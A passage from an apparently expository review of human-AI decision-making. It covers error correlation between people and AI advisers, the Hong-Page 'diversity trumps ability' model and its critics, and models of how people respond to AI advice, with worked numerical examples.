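That is a small amount, and it depends heavily on who is more accurate to begin with. The table holds the human's error at 10 and starts with a correlation of 0.4.

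| AI's error at a correlation of 0.4 | Pair's error | AI's error that gives the same result at a correlation of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.37 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 4.97 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 |

If the human and the AI are equally accurate, removing the correlation between their errors is worth up to a 50% increase in the AI's error, but only 2% if the AI is five times as accurate as the human. The case for giving up accuracy to make an AI reason differently is therefore strongest for tasks that people and AI do about equally well, and it weakens as AI becomes more accurate than people.

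Errors that tend to run opposite to the human's would help more. If a developer could change the correlation from 0.4 to −0.4, an AI error that started at 5 could rise to about 8.3 without making the combined judgment less accurate. All of these figures assume that whoever combines the judgments knows the error sizes and the correlation and uses the best weights.

### An adviser of unknown quality

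Often nobody knows how accurate an AI adviser is. A scientist who asks a new language model to predict the results of planned experiments can easily check how often it agrees with the scientist's own predictions, but has to run the experiments to find out how often it is right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, by Yewon Byun and Bryan Wilder, models this situation mathematically. It assumes that the person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how those estimates vary together with the AI's, but not how closely the AI's estimates track the truth.

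The person can't be sure how good the AI is, so they consider every level of quality that fits what they know. They then look for a rule that does at least as well as ignoring the AI at all of those levels, and better at one or more. Byun and Wilder call this robust complementarity, but it is the weaker standard of improving on the person alone.

The resulting rule is a cautious adjustment. The person uses their own estimate to predict the AI's answer and measures how far the actual answer departs from that prediction. They then move their estimate a small step in the direction of the departure. The step adds some noise, which reduces accuracy in proportion to the square of the step's size. But if the departures tend to point towards the truth, the benefit is proportional to the step's size, so a small enough step always improves accuracy on average.

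Combining the two judgments helps only if the AI's departures from the person's judgment point towards the truth, and the correlation between their errors bears on whether they do. Suppose the person assumes that the AI tracks the truth at least slightly. If its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, it must be contributing something the person lacks, so an improvement is guaranteed. If the errors are positively correlated, there is no such guarantee, because the AI may track the truth only by echoing the person, in which case its departures would be noise or worse.

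A positive correlation isn't always fatal, and Byun and Wilder give the exact condition. It uses covariance, which is correlation before anyone rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. Three quantities matter:

- δ, the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth that the person is prepared to assume;
- γ, the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that is still possible;
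- v, the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise.

A cautious step towards the AI is guaranteed to help if and only if γ is less than δ × v. The largest guaranteed reduction in average squared error is (δ × v − γ)², divided by the variance of the AI's estimates.

Suppose the truth has a variance of 100, and the person's estimates account for half of that variance. The person's average squared error is then 50, and v is 0.5. Let the AI's estimates also have a variance of 100, and let δ be 40, so that γ has to stay below 20. If γ is 0, the person can be sure of reducing the squared error from 50 to 46. If γ is 10, which here means an error correlation of about 0.22, the person can only be sure of reducing it to 49. If γ is 20, a correlation of about 0.44, no reduction is guaranteed.

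The condition is easier to meet when the AI's estimates are better or the person's are worse, since worse estimates mean a higher v for the person. In one of the paper's simulations, the error correlation was 0.8, and the cautious rule clearly helped only when the person's estimates were noisier than the AI's. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation, in which the person gains from the AI mainly because their own judgment is poor.

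None of this applies to a person who knows exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth. That person gains from any information in the AI's estimates that they lack, even if the errors are strongly correlated, for the same reason that a negative weight could help in the earlier example. A positive correlation does so much harm because of uncertainty about the AI's quality.

Byun and Wilder extend the result from estimating a number to choosing whether to invest in a project. In that version, the person lets the AI overrule them only if even the most pessimistic reading of its signal justifies doing so. Byun and Wilder also prove a version for errors that aren't bell-shaped. It requires that the AI's estimate rise with the truth at some minimum rate everywhere, and that the AI's expected error not rise as the person's error rises.

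### Human and model errors in forecasting

Data from Byun and Wilder help show whether real models meet the condition. They compared human forecasts with those of two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, on two sets of questions. ForecastBench, which asks about future events and data series, supplied 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 questions. The other set came from TESS, an American programme of survey experiments in social science, and asked for the effect size in each of 43 experiments. Human and model errors were positively correlated on both sets, at 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on TESS.

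The ForecastBench figure probably overstates how similarly humans and AI reason. An event either happens or it doesn't, so two forecasters who both say 50% every time will have perfectly correlated errors even if they have nothing else in common. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514 before any adjustment, about twice the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored. An error that large suggests some cause besides ordinary shared misjudgment. TESS is the better test because its answers are quantities that forecasters can overestimate or underestimate by varying amounts.

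Byun and Wilder then tried to change the correlation by varying the models' prompts. Some prompts told the model to predict the human error and correct for it. Others told it to reason differently from its own first attempt or from a human, and one withheld background information. They tried seven strategies on ForecastBench and five on TESS. The correlation turned negative in only one of the 12 combinations, when a prompt on TESS asked for "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

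The TESS results for some of these prompts are below. Squared errors are in thousandths. The human forecasts alone scored 5.24 after the best rescaling.

| Prompt | Error correlation | Model's squared error | Squared error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 28.5 | 5.10 |
| Predict the human error and correct it | 0.18 | 23.0 | 5.20 |
| Reason differently from the first attempt | 0.21 | 18.5 | 5.19 |
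| Take the opposite view | −0.34 | 35.1 | 4.90 |

The least accurate version of the model improved human judgments the most when combined with them. It reduced the human error by about 6%, compared with about 3% for the ordinary prompt, although its own squared error was nearly a quarter higher. In these data, the benefit of differing from humans outweighed the loss of accuracy. The gains are small, though, and come from only 43 experiments.

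The guarantee requires the AI to track the truth as well as err differently from people, so advisers should not simply contradict people. An AI that reversed every human forecast would make errors opposite to the human's, but it would add no information. Asking a model to differ did not reliably make it differ, either. On ForecastBench, telling the model to correct the human error raised the correlation from 0.96 to nearly 1.

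### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions are yes-or-no choices rather than estimates of a quantity, such as whether a radiologist should call a patient back. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that there is no safe general method for combining two opinions on such decisions.

These models assume that both parties state calibrated probabilities, meaning that 60% of the cases to which a party gives a 60% chance turn out to be positive. A rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or by following whichever party is more confident. Peng and colleagues require only that the rule never do worse than the less accurate party. They prove that even under this very weak requirement, any fixed rule must follow the same party every time, except when the other party is completely certain.

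The proof constructs situations in which a rule fails. Here is a small one for 34 imaginary patients, built in the same way.

| Patients | Human's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | Ill |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | Ill |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | Healthy |
| 12 | 20% | 0% | Healthy |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | Healthy |

The human and the AI are both calibrated. Of the five patients to whom the human gives a 60% chance of illness, three are ill, and of the 15 given a 20% chance, three are ill. The same is true of the AI. If each calls a patient ill whenever the probability is above 50%, each classifies 29 of the 34 patients correctly.

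Averaging the two probabilities gives each of the six ill patients a 40% chance of being ill, so the rule classifies everyone as healthy and is right about only 28 patients. That is worse than either adviser alone, even though both are well calibrated and the rule is sensible. Following the more confident adviser gives the same verdicts, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is.

The averaged probabilities are better forecasts, though, with a total squared error of 2.76 over the 34 patients, compared with 3.6 for either party. The diversity prediction theorem guarantees that averaging never has a larger squared error than the worse party, and Peng and colleagues note that averaging is safe by this measure. The guarantee does not extend to decisions based on the forecasts.

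The exception for certainty suggests an arrangement that does work, in which the human decides but the AI overrules when it is completely sure. In the example, the AI would correct the human's two false alarms, and the pair would be right about 31 patients. Being 95% sure isn't enough in general, because an AI that is right in 95% of all the cases where it is that confident may be right much less often when the human disagrees.

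The theorem shows that calibration alone can't guarantee that combining opinions will succeed. It doesn't show that combining them usually fails, and the worst cases in the proof may be rare in practice. Still, it helps explain why confidence is a disappointing guide to whom to believe, as Shi and colleagues found when they tried to combine the judgments of human committees with a model's on questions about AI safety.

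Ferrario has a related result about the oracle ceiling for yes-or-no questions. The truth lies at one end of the probability scale, so one of the two stated probabilities is always at least as close to it as any probability between them. A rule that settles on a probability between the two therefore can't beat someone who always picks the closer one. When the two judgments are estimates of a quantity, the truth can lie between them, so their average can beat both. For example, if the truth is 100 and the estimates are 90 and 112, the average is 101.

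To beat the better opinion on a yes-or-no question, the combined probability has to be higher or lower than both individual probabilities. Suppose illness and health are equally likely beforehand, and a doctor puts the probability of illness at 70% while an AI puts it at 80%. If their evidence is independent, the correct combined probability is about 90%, because each has a reason that the other lacked. If both relied on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement adds little, and 90% would be overconfident. How far the combined probability should move beyond the two opinions therefore depends on how much evidence they share. In simulations, Ferrario found that making the combined probability more extreme could beat the better opinion, but a few confident mistakes could cancel many small gains.

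Peng and colleagues identify two ways around their theorem. One is independence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote is more accurate than any single juror if the jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time. A person and an AI cannot simply be assumed to judge independently, especially if the AI was trained on human writing. The other is a joint record of both parties' estimates and the actual outcomes. Anyone with such a record for the 34 patients would notice that the patient is ill whenever one party estimates 60% and the other 20%, and would get all 34 right.

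A joint record helps only if it carries over to new questions. Byun and Wilder tested this by learning the best weights for humans and models on some topics and applying them to another. For survey experiments on gender norms, the transferred weights did about as well as weights learned on the topic itself. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, their squared error was about six times as large. On ForecastBench questions about prices, the transferred weights did better, perhaps because there were more data to learn them from. A developer who retrains a model to make its errors less like people's also makes the old joint record out of date, so users need a new one before they can know how much weight to give the model.

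## The Hong–Page model of diverse problem solvers and its critics

Two engineers who want a more efficient engine can cooperate by having one start from the other's best design and look for improvements the other missed. Averaging their designs wouldn't help, because a design halfway between two good ones may not even run. Hong and Page (2004) modelled this kind of cooperation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* and concluded that "diversity trumps ability". In their simulations, a team drawn at random from a large pool usually beat a team of the pool's best performers. By diversity they meant cognitive diversity, or differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. If the same held for AI advisers, a developer might be right to build one that is worse on its own but searches differently.

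### How the simulation works

The problem is a ring of 2,000 points. Each point represents a possible answer, and its height, a random number between 0 and 100, is how good the answer is. A searcher has three different step sizes from 1 to 12, used in a fixed order. For example, the searcher (1, 4, 11) checks the point 1 place clockwise and moves there if it is higher. From its current point, it then checks 4 places ahead, then 11, then 1 again, moving whenever it finds a higher point and stopping when none of its steps leads higher. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such searchers. Hong and Page scored each one by starting it from every point on the ring and averaging the heights at which it stopped.

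Each group searches in relay. The first searcher continues until it gets stuck, the second starts from that point, and so on through the group. The group repeats this cycle until no member can find a higher value. Hong and Page compared a group of the ten top-scoring searchers with a group of ten drawn at random.

A ring of eight points is enough to show how a random group can win. After H, the ring returns to A.

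| Point | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 95 | 60 | 50 | 100 |

Each searcher here has two different step sizes, chosen from 1, 2 and 3 and tried in order, which makes six possible searchers. Starting from A, searcher (2, 1) looks 2 ahead to C, which is higher, and moves there. It then moves 1 ahead to D and 2 ahead to F. G, 1 ahead of F, is lower, so the searcher looks 2 ahead instead and moves to H, the highest point. Starting from B, it moves to D and then to E, where it is stuck at 95 because F and G are both lower. The table gives every move of every searcher.

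| Start | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A-C-D-F-H | A-B-D-E | A-B-E-H | A-D-E-H | A-C-F-H | A-D-F-H |
| B | B-D-E | B-D-E | B-E-H | B-E-H | B-D-G | B-E-H |
| C | C-E | C-D-F-H | C-D-G-H | C-F | C-E-H | C-F-H |
| D | D-F-H | D-E | D-E-H | D-G-H | D-F-H | D-G |
| E | E | E | E-H | E-H | E-H | E-H |
| F | F-H | F-H | F | F | F-H | F-H |
| G | G-H | G-H | G-H | G-H | G | G |
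| H | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Average height reached | 98.1 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

The two best searchers, (2, 1) and (1, 2), use the same steps in opposite orders, so they get stuck in the same places. If (2, 1) goes first, the pair averages 98.1, the same as (2, 1) alone. The searchers (3, 1) and (2, 3) rank fourth and joint last, but together they average 100. When (3, 1) starts from C or F, it gets stuck at F, and (2, 3) then steps from F to H. From every other start, (3, 1) reaches H by itself.

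Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 have all three step sizes between them and always reach H. A pair drawn at random averages about 98.5, slightly more than the top two. But the random pair's advantage depends on the heights. If E, F and G were 90, 80 and 70, the two best searchers would be (1, 3) and (2, 1), which have all three step sizes between them and so would always reach H.

On the full-size ring, the random groups did better in every version that Hong and Page tabulated. These are averages over 50 trials.

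| Group size | Largest step | Top-scoring group | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues confirmed the result within the model's own set-up by repeating the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random rings. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the top-scoring groups 92.53, and the random group scored higher on 97.6% of the rings.

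Choosing a diverse group also sacrifices little individual ability, because the searchers' scores are so close. In a run that Hong and Page call representative, the best of the 1,320 searchers scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Picking ten at random instead of the ten best lowered the average individual score by 1.5 points, from 87.1 to 85.6, and raised the group score by the same amount, from 93.2 to 94.7.

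### The theorem

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the logic of the simulation. In plain words, it assumes that:

1. there is a finite number of possible answers, and one of them is best;
2. a searcher never ends with a worse answer than it started with, and gains nothing by searching again from where it stopped;
3. no searcher finds the best answer from every starting point;
4. at every answer except the best, at least one searcher in the pool can move on;
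5. one searcher has a higher average score than all the others;
6. a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck.

Hong and Page then draw searchers from the pool at random, and the same searcher can be drawn many times. They conclude that, with probability 1, there are numbers N₁ and a larger N such that N₁ randomly drawn searchers do better together than the best N₁ out of N.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die whose six faces each stand for one searcher in the pool. Fifty throws will produce a group that includes all six searchers more than 99.9% of the time. By assumptions 4 and 6, a group that includes everyone always finds the best answer. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and only the best 50 results are kept, all 50 will be copies of the best searcher, which will have come up about 1,667 times.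 By assumption 2, these copies do no better together than one does alone, and by assumption 3, a single searcher sometimes fails to find the best answer.

Thompson concludes from this that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, since a group that always succeeds must beat a searcher that doesn't. Thompson also concludes that it has no bearing on hiring, because an employer can't pick 50 people from six applicants or hire 50 copies of the best one. Page, by contrast, had written in a 2007 book that the theorem's claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

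In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Álvaro Romaniega removes the clones and the probability from the theorem. This leaves the result that the whole pool working together beats its best member. Hong and Page had introduced their result with the example of an employer who tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 with the highest scores and 20 picked at random. Romaniega points out that the theorem instead compares one top scorer with a group large enough to include everyone it needs.

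Hong and Page describe the identical top performers as an artifact of the simple version with finitely many answers, and refer to a more general version in which the best are similar but not the same. Their argument then depends on top performers being similar, but they can easily differ. Romaniega shows this with two searchers who tie for best. Suppose four answers are worth 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One searcher gets from the third to the best but can't move from the first two. The other gets from the first two to the third but no further. Both average 0.625 across the four starting points, and together they always find the best answer, so no group can beat them.

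Thompson also found a mistake in the theorem as published. Assumption 4 requires that some searcher can move on from any answer except the best, but if two answers are equally good, searchers can move from one to the other without improving. The theorem therefore needs to assume that no two answers tie. Page replied in 2015, and Grim and colleagues agree that the gap is easy to close. They add that Page's 2007 book already included an assumption that closes it.

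One criticism of the theorem is overstated. Romaniega gives an example with three searchers and four answers, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and says that a random group can't outperform the best searcher unless it includes that searcher.

| Start | Best searcher ends at | Second searcher ends at | Third searcher ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
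| d | d | d | d |
| Average value | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

But the second and third searchers together get from a to b and then to c. Their average value is 0.81, higher than 0.75, although they reach d only if they start there. Weaker searchers can beat a stronger one without its help, as they also did on the eight-point ring.

More seriously, the assumptions fail in Hong and Page's own simulation. Thompson notes that a searcher on the second-highest point can move on only if the highest point is within reach. With steps of up to 20 on a ring of 2,000 random heights, the chance of that is 1%. In the other 99% of cases, no searcher in the pool can leave the second-highest point, contrary to assumption 4. The theorem therefore can't be used to support the simulation's results, and Grim and colleagues treat the simulation as the main evidence.

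### Randomness or coverage?

Thompson reproduced the simulation but disputed the explanation. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm, so perhaps the random groups did better because they were random. If diversity were the cause, groups built to be as diverse as possible should do even better. Thompson built several such groups of ten, and each scored below the median of 200 random groups.

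The test used Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, which compares two searchers position by position. By that measure, (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) differ completely because their numbers differ in every position. But both use the same three steps, so they get stuck at the same points and can't help each other. The two top searchers on the eight-point ring have the same problem.

Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, proposed in 2019 to measure coverage instead, meaning the number of available step sizes that a group's members have between them. Grim and colleagues report that groups chosen to maximise coverage, without any randomness, significantly outperformed random groups. This answers Thompson's objection about the cause. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, likewise conclude that coverage, rather than order, seems to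 explain most of the benefit on rings like these.

The two groups that Thompson printed as examples fit this explanation. They come from a version with steps of up to 20.

| Group of ten | Position-by-position diversity (out of 135) | Step sizes covered (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring | 120 | 10 |
| Random | 131 | 19 |

Hong and Page's measure barely distinguishes the groups, but the random one has nearly twice as many step sizes to try. That is more than usual, since ten random searchers cover about 16 on average. A group can also score the full 135 on their measure while using only ten step sizes, if each member uses them in a different order. So Thompson was right that the diversity Hong and Page measured wasn't what helped, although the number of step sizes, a better measure of diversity, does explain the result.

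Thompson also objects that the task is contrived, because anyone who could check all 2,000 points would find the highest without a group. Grim and colleagues reply that one could call almost any computer model in social science artificial. They report that Daniel Kuehn, in a 2017 reply, also found that Thompson's remaining criticisms did little damage to how political theorists use the result. Still, the artificiality matters to anyone applying the result. The model represents problems too large to search exhaustively, and a varied group helps only because each member can check so few points.

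### When skill carries over to new problems

In the original simulation, the searcher that does best on one random ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Ordinary expertise should carry over, so that someone who is good at judging the fuel economy of this year's cars is also good at judging next year's. Grim and colleagues suggest that the top searchers are better described as the luckiest. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, explain that a random ring, being so jagged, represents a problem that none of the searchers understands at all.

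To model problems where understanding helps, Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother by setting random heights only at some points and joining those points with straight lines. When the points were more than about four places apart on average, groups of top scorers outscored random groups, but only slightly. At an average spacing of six, the groups of top scorers got 0.760 and the random groups 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. On smoother rings, a searcher's score on one ring also began to predict its score on another, so it became reasonable to call the top scorers experts.

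In the table of winning steps, almost all of these experts had steps of 1 and 12 when the spacing was eight. A step of 1 lets the searcher climb whatever slope it is on, and a step of 12 has the best chance of jumping across a valley. A random group may have more kinds of step, but most of the extra ones help little on this kind of problem.

Grim and colleagues don't conclude that ability wins in general, because other changes brought the advantage of random groups back:

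- **More methods to choose from.** At a spacing of eight, random groups won again when steps could be as large as 24. Roughly speaking, they won when the largest step was at least three times the spacing.
- **Searching at the same time.** If all members search from the same point and then move to the best point that anyone found, random groups do better than they do in a relay. Hong and Page had reported that the choice made no difference.
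- **Larger groups.** In tests with groups of three, six and nine, the smallest groups favoured the top scorers most.

Groups that mixed top scorers with random searchers often beat groups made up of only one or the other. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that the models are inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. Diversity may sometimes beat ability, but the models don't give reliable evidence of when. The evidence from actual groups is also mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), diversity has mattered more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, but ability has tended to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems.

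Romaniega proves that "ability trumps diversity" under assumptions of the same general kind, which shows how easily the theorem can be reversed. This version has no clones, members speak up at random, and they can disagree, so one member can undo another's change and leave the group deadlocked. The able group's members never make an answer worse. They all agree on the solution in some situations, and in the others only one of them has a different idea. In the diverse group, somebody has a different idea in almost every situation, but members sometimes make an answer worse. Under these assumptions, the able group does better at reaching the best answer.

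This theorem is open to the same complaint as the original, since its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Romaniega accepts this and claims no social significance for the theorem. But it does show that Hong and Page's most important assumption is that the group never adopts a bad idea, so bad ideas do no harm. Once the group can adopt bad ideas, its variety harms it as well as helping it.

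### Yes-or-no questions

A radiologist deciding whether to recall a patient has two options, not a ring of them to search. The theorem's assumptions contradict each other when there are only two possible answers. By assumption 4, some searcher can leave the wrong answer, and it can only move to the right one. By assumption 2, that searcher stays at the right answer if it starts there. It therefore always ends at the right answer, which assumption 3 rules out. John Weymark proved in 2015 that models of this type don't apply to two-option problems.

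In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf builds a different model for these questions. Each person consults a few sources, such as newspapers, witnesses or measuring instruments, and adopts the answer that most of their sources support. Each source points to the right answer with a certain probability, independently of the others. Two people who consult the same source are likely to make the same mistakes.

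Duijf gives two examples, both with 18 sources and teams of three people who consult three sources each. In the first, four sources are right 90% of the time and the rest 50%. If the experts pool what they learn from the four good sources and toss a coin to break ties, they are right about 97% of the time, while a team that consults nine of the other sources is right 50% of the time. In the second, four sources are right 60% of the time and the rest 59%. The experts still consult only the best four and are right about 65% of the time, while a team that consults nine different sources is right about 71% of the time, because the experts' slightly better sources don't make up for the overlap in what they consult.

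In the main simulations, Duijf compared teams of nine in which each member consulted five of 13 or 17 sources. Diverse teams won when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average. Expert teams won at 55% and 60%, when some sources were useless or misleading, and in most cases at 65%. Sharing all their evidence rather than only their opinions made little difference. When members shared only opinions, the expert team was never more than 1.7 percentage points better than its best member.

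Duijf concludes that a team should be diverse but should exclude weak evidence. Byun and Wilder's guarantee for combining estimates similarly requires the AI to track the truth as well as err differently. In Duijf's model, a question is hard because the evidence is poor, and on such questions it was better to rely on the few good sources. This doesn't fit the popular idea that diversity helps most on hard problems.

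### One person with one AI adviser

None of these papers models a person with an AI adviser, so what follows is inferred from their results. Hong and Page ask which group to pick from a large pool, but someone who wants advice is already in the group and only has to choose the AI. Suppose that person searches the eight-point ring by (2, 1). The highest-scoring remaining searcher, (1, 2), adds nothing, while any of the other four would raise the pair's average to 100 despite scoring lower alone. If the person searches by (3, 1) instead, the top scorer, (2, 1), is as good a partner as any, and only (1, 3) adds nothing.

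So the model gives a reason to want an adviser that can move on from where its user gets stuck, but no reason to prefer a weaker one. The strongest available adviser may be able to do this. The full-size simulation favours random groups partly because the best of 1,320 similar searchers resemble one another. The best AI doesn't have to resemble its user in that way, though training on human judgment might make it do so. The simulated searchers also differ only slightly in ability, unlike many people and current AI. Grim and colleagues found that top scorers had the greatest advantage in the smallest groups they tried, so a group of two, such as a user and an adviser, is unlikely to show a general advantage for diversity.

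Thompson's objection about clones is weaker when the problem solvers are AIs. A company can't hire 50 copies of its best engineer, but it can easily run 50 copies of its best model, so people do face a choice between many copies of one searcher and a mixed group. Thompson observes that algorithms, unlike people, can duplicate each other exactly.

It is less clear whether 50 copies would do no better than one. Romaniega imagines a group of Einsteins dividing up the work, and copies of a language model can do that too. They can also give different answers to the same question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. But copies would still tend to share blind spots from their training. That is an argument for using several different models, as *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* recommends, but not for using models that differ from people.

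The relay also assumes perfect communication. Each searcher takes over exactly where the last one stopped, and in the main simulation all of them see the same ring in the same order. They share what Hong and Page call a "perspective", a way of representing the problem, and differ only in their "heuristics", or methods of search. Perspectives and heuristics correspond to an adviser's concepts and procedure, two of the four ways it can differ from a person. The simulation is therefore most relevant to an adviser that uses familiar concepts but follows a different procedure. Hong and Page report similar results when the perspectives differ instead, but only for searchers that can still hand over an answer without misunderstanding.

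Hankins and colleagues added misunderstandings to the model and, in some versions, made them depend on how much the searchers differed. Diverse teams still tended to win, but the size of the benefit depended on the problem and on how the team worked together. A way of working that limited the damage in one setting made it worse in another. In some cases misunderstandings even helped, perhaps because a garbled message can move a searcher off a point where it would have been stuck. A person and an AI that uses unfamiliar concepts could therefore still gain from each other, but the model can't show how much of that gain they would lose to misunderstandings.

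Duijf's model is the better guide for yes-or-no advice, and it can be reduced to two parties. A person who follows the majority of three independent sources, each right 70% of the time, is right 78.4% of the time. An adviser with the same three sources doesn't change this. If the adviser brings three other sources that are equally good, and the two parties count all six equally, they are right 83.7% of the time. But if the adviser's sources are each right only 60% of the time, the pair is right 76.6% of the time, and the person would do better without advice. A person who knew which sources were weaker could avoid this loss by giving them less weight.

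Searchers on a ring never face that problem, because they can see how high each point is. Hankins and colleagues call this "evaluative consensus", meaning that everyone agrees on the merits of an answer once somebody has found it. This assumption fits a proof that a computer can check or a material that a laboratory can test fairly well, but it fits a mammogram poorly. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems when it is hard to demonstrate which answer is right.

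On the small ring, an adviser with steps of 2 and 3 might suggest that a person stuck at E with 95 points consider G and H. If the person can see the heights, they will move to H and gain 5 points, but if they can't and pick blindly among E, G and H, they will average about 82.

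## Models of a person who decides whether to follow the advice

An adviser may catch a mistake without changing the decision, because the person may not listen. The formulas for weighting two judgments assume that somebody applies the best weights, and Hong and Page's searchers always adopt a better solution when a teammate finds one. A doctor reading an AI's recommendation may give it the wrong weight, or reject it even when it is better than the doctor's own judgment. A developer who wants better decisions therefore has to predict how the person will respond, and the AI that is most accurate on its own may not be the one that helps most.

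Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, took an early approach to this problem by fitting an adviser to one expert's habits. The expert first practises with an ordinary AI model on cases where mistakes do no harm. The records show where the expert tends to err, and how likely the expert is to accept contradictory advice, given how confident each side is. If p is the chance that the expert accepts a contradiction, the expected loss from making it is

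p × (loss if the AI is wrong) + (1 − p) × (loss if the expert is wrong) + α

where α is the cost of the time the expert spends sorting out the disagreement. The adviser withholds its advice whenever silence has a lower expected loss.

Suppose an AI contradicts a doctor on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 70 of them. If the doctor accepts half of the contradictions at random, the doctor's errors fall from 70 to 50. The contradictions are then worthwhile if an error does more harm than five disagreements. If the doctor accepts only one contradiction in ten, the errors fall only to 66, and an error has to do more harm than 25 disagreements.

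In simulations, Wolczynski and colleagues found that their prototype adviser added more value than advisers trained only to be accurate, and avoided making the expert's decisions worse. But they treat the expert's habits as fixed, so what the adviser recommends in one case doesn't affect whether the expert follows its advice in the next.

### When contradiction costs trust

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person has an answer and a level of confidence before seeing the AI's recommendation, and then follows this rule:

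- If their confidence is above a threshold, they keep their own answer.
- If it is below the threshold, they follow the AI with probability r and otherwise keep their own answer.
- The probability r equals 1 − d, where d is the share of the confident cases on which the AI contradicts them.

If the AI contradicts a person on 40% of the cases they feel confident about, they follow its advice on 60% of the cases they feel unsure about.

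Let u be the share of cases on which the person is unsure. On those cases, let h be the person's error rate and m the AI's. Let c be the person's error rate on confident cases. The error rate after advice is

(1 − u)·c + u·[m + (h − m)·d]

The first part is fixed because no adviser in this model can change a confident answer. The second part is the AI's error rate on unsure cases plus a penalty for contradiction. Here are two advisers for a person who errs on 50% of unsure cases.

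| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's error rate on unsure cases | 10% | 20% |
| Share of confident cases on which it contradicts the person | 40% | 10% |
| Share of unsure cases on which the person follows it | 60% | 90% |
| Person's error rate on unsure cases after advice | 26% | 23% |

With adviser A, the error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%. With adviser B, it is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. The person does better with adviser B, even though adviser A makes half as many errors where the person needs help. Adviser A would be better if it contradicted the person on fewer than 32.5% of confident cases.

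The penalty for ignoring the adviser is proportional to h − m, the adviser's advantage over the person on unsure cases. If contradiction rose by 10 percentage points, the person's error rate would rise by 4 points with adviser A and 3 points with adviser B.

### One model or two

The ideal adviser in this model agrees with the person when the person is confident and is accurate when the person is unsure. Amin, Yin and Khanna argue that a single AI model can't be the best at both. In their invented example, a college admissions committee is confident about privileged applicants, for whom test scores are the better guide, and unsure about underprivileged applicants, for whom school grades are the better guide. A simple formula that gives each measure a fixed weight for all applicants has to compromise between the two groups.

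They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. As the model approaches the greatest agreement it can reach, the accuracy it loses on unsure cases per unit of agreement gained grows without limit. The proof assumes that adjustments that improve agreement keep making the model worse on unsure cases.

The tradeoff between accuracy and agreement also depends on how often the confident person is right. If the person is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the model's errors are independent of the person's, making the model 10 points more accurate on those questions raises agreement by 8 points. If the person is right 60% of the time, agreement rises by only 2 points. At 50%, greater accuracy does not change agreement, so the model can gain trust only by copying the person's mistakes.

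In the proposed solution, developers train one model to match people's answers where people are confident, and another to find the correct answers where people are unsure. A switch then shows the person the more confident model's recommendation. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that this works almost as well as knowing when the person is confident, provided that the matching model is always the more confident one when the person is confident.

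To the user, though, two models and a switch are one adviser that takes an image and returns one recommendation. The trade-off therefore limits models that are too simple to treat different kinds of cases differently, and a larger model might learn to do so without a separate switch. In the admissions simulation, the switch also had each applicant's group, while the single model had only grades and test scores.

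The more realistic test used photographs of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise with confidence, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. Amin, Yin and Khanna estimated people's errors and confidence from 4,644 labels that volunteers or paid workers had given to 500 images. They then simulated a person who responded to each adviser according to their rule, so no real person received advice. The simulated person was right 65.1% of the time without advice.

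| Adviser | Adviser alone | Simulated person with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to match confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained to help unsure people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the best joint result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
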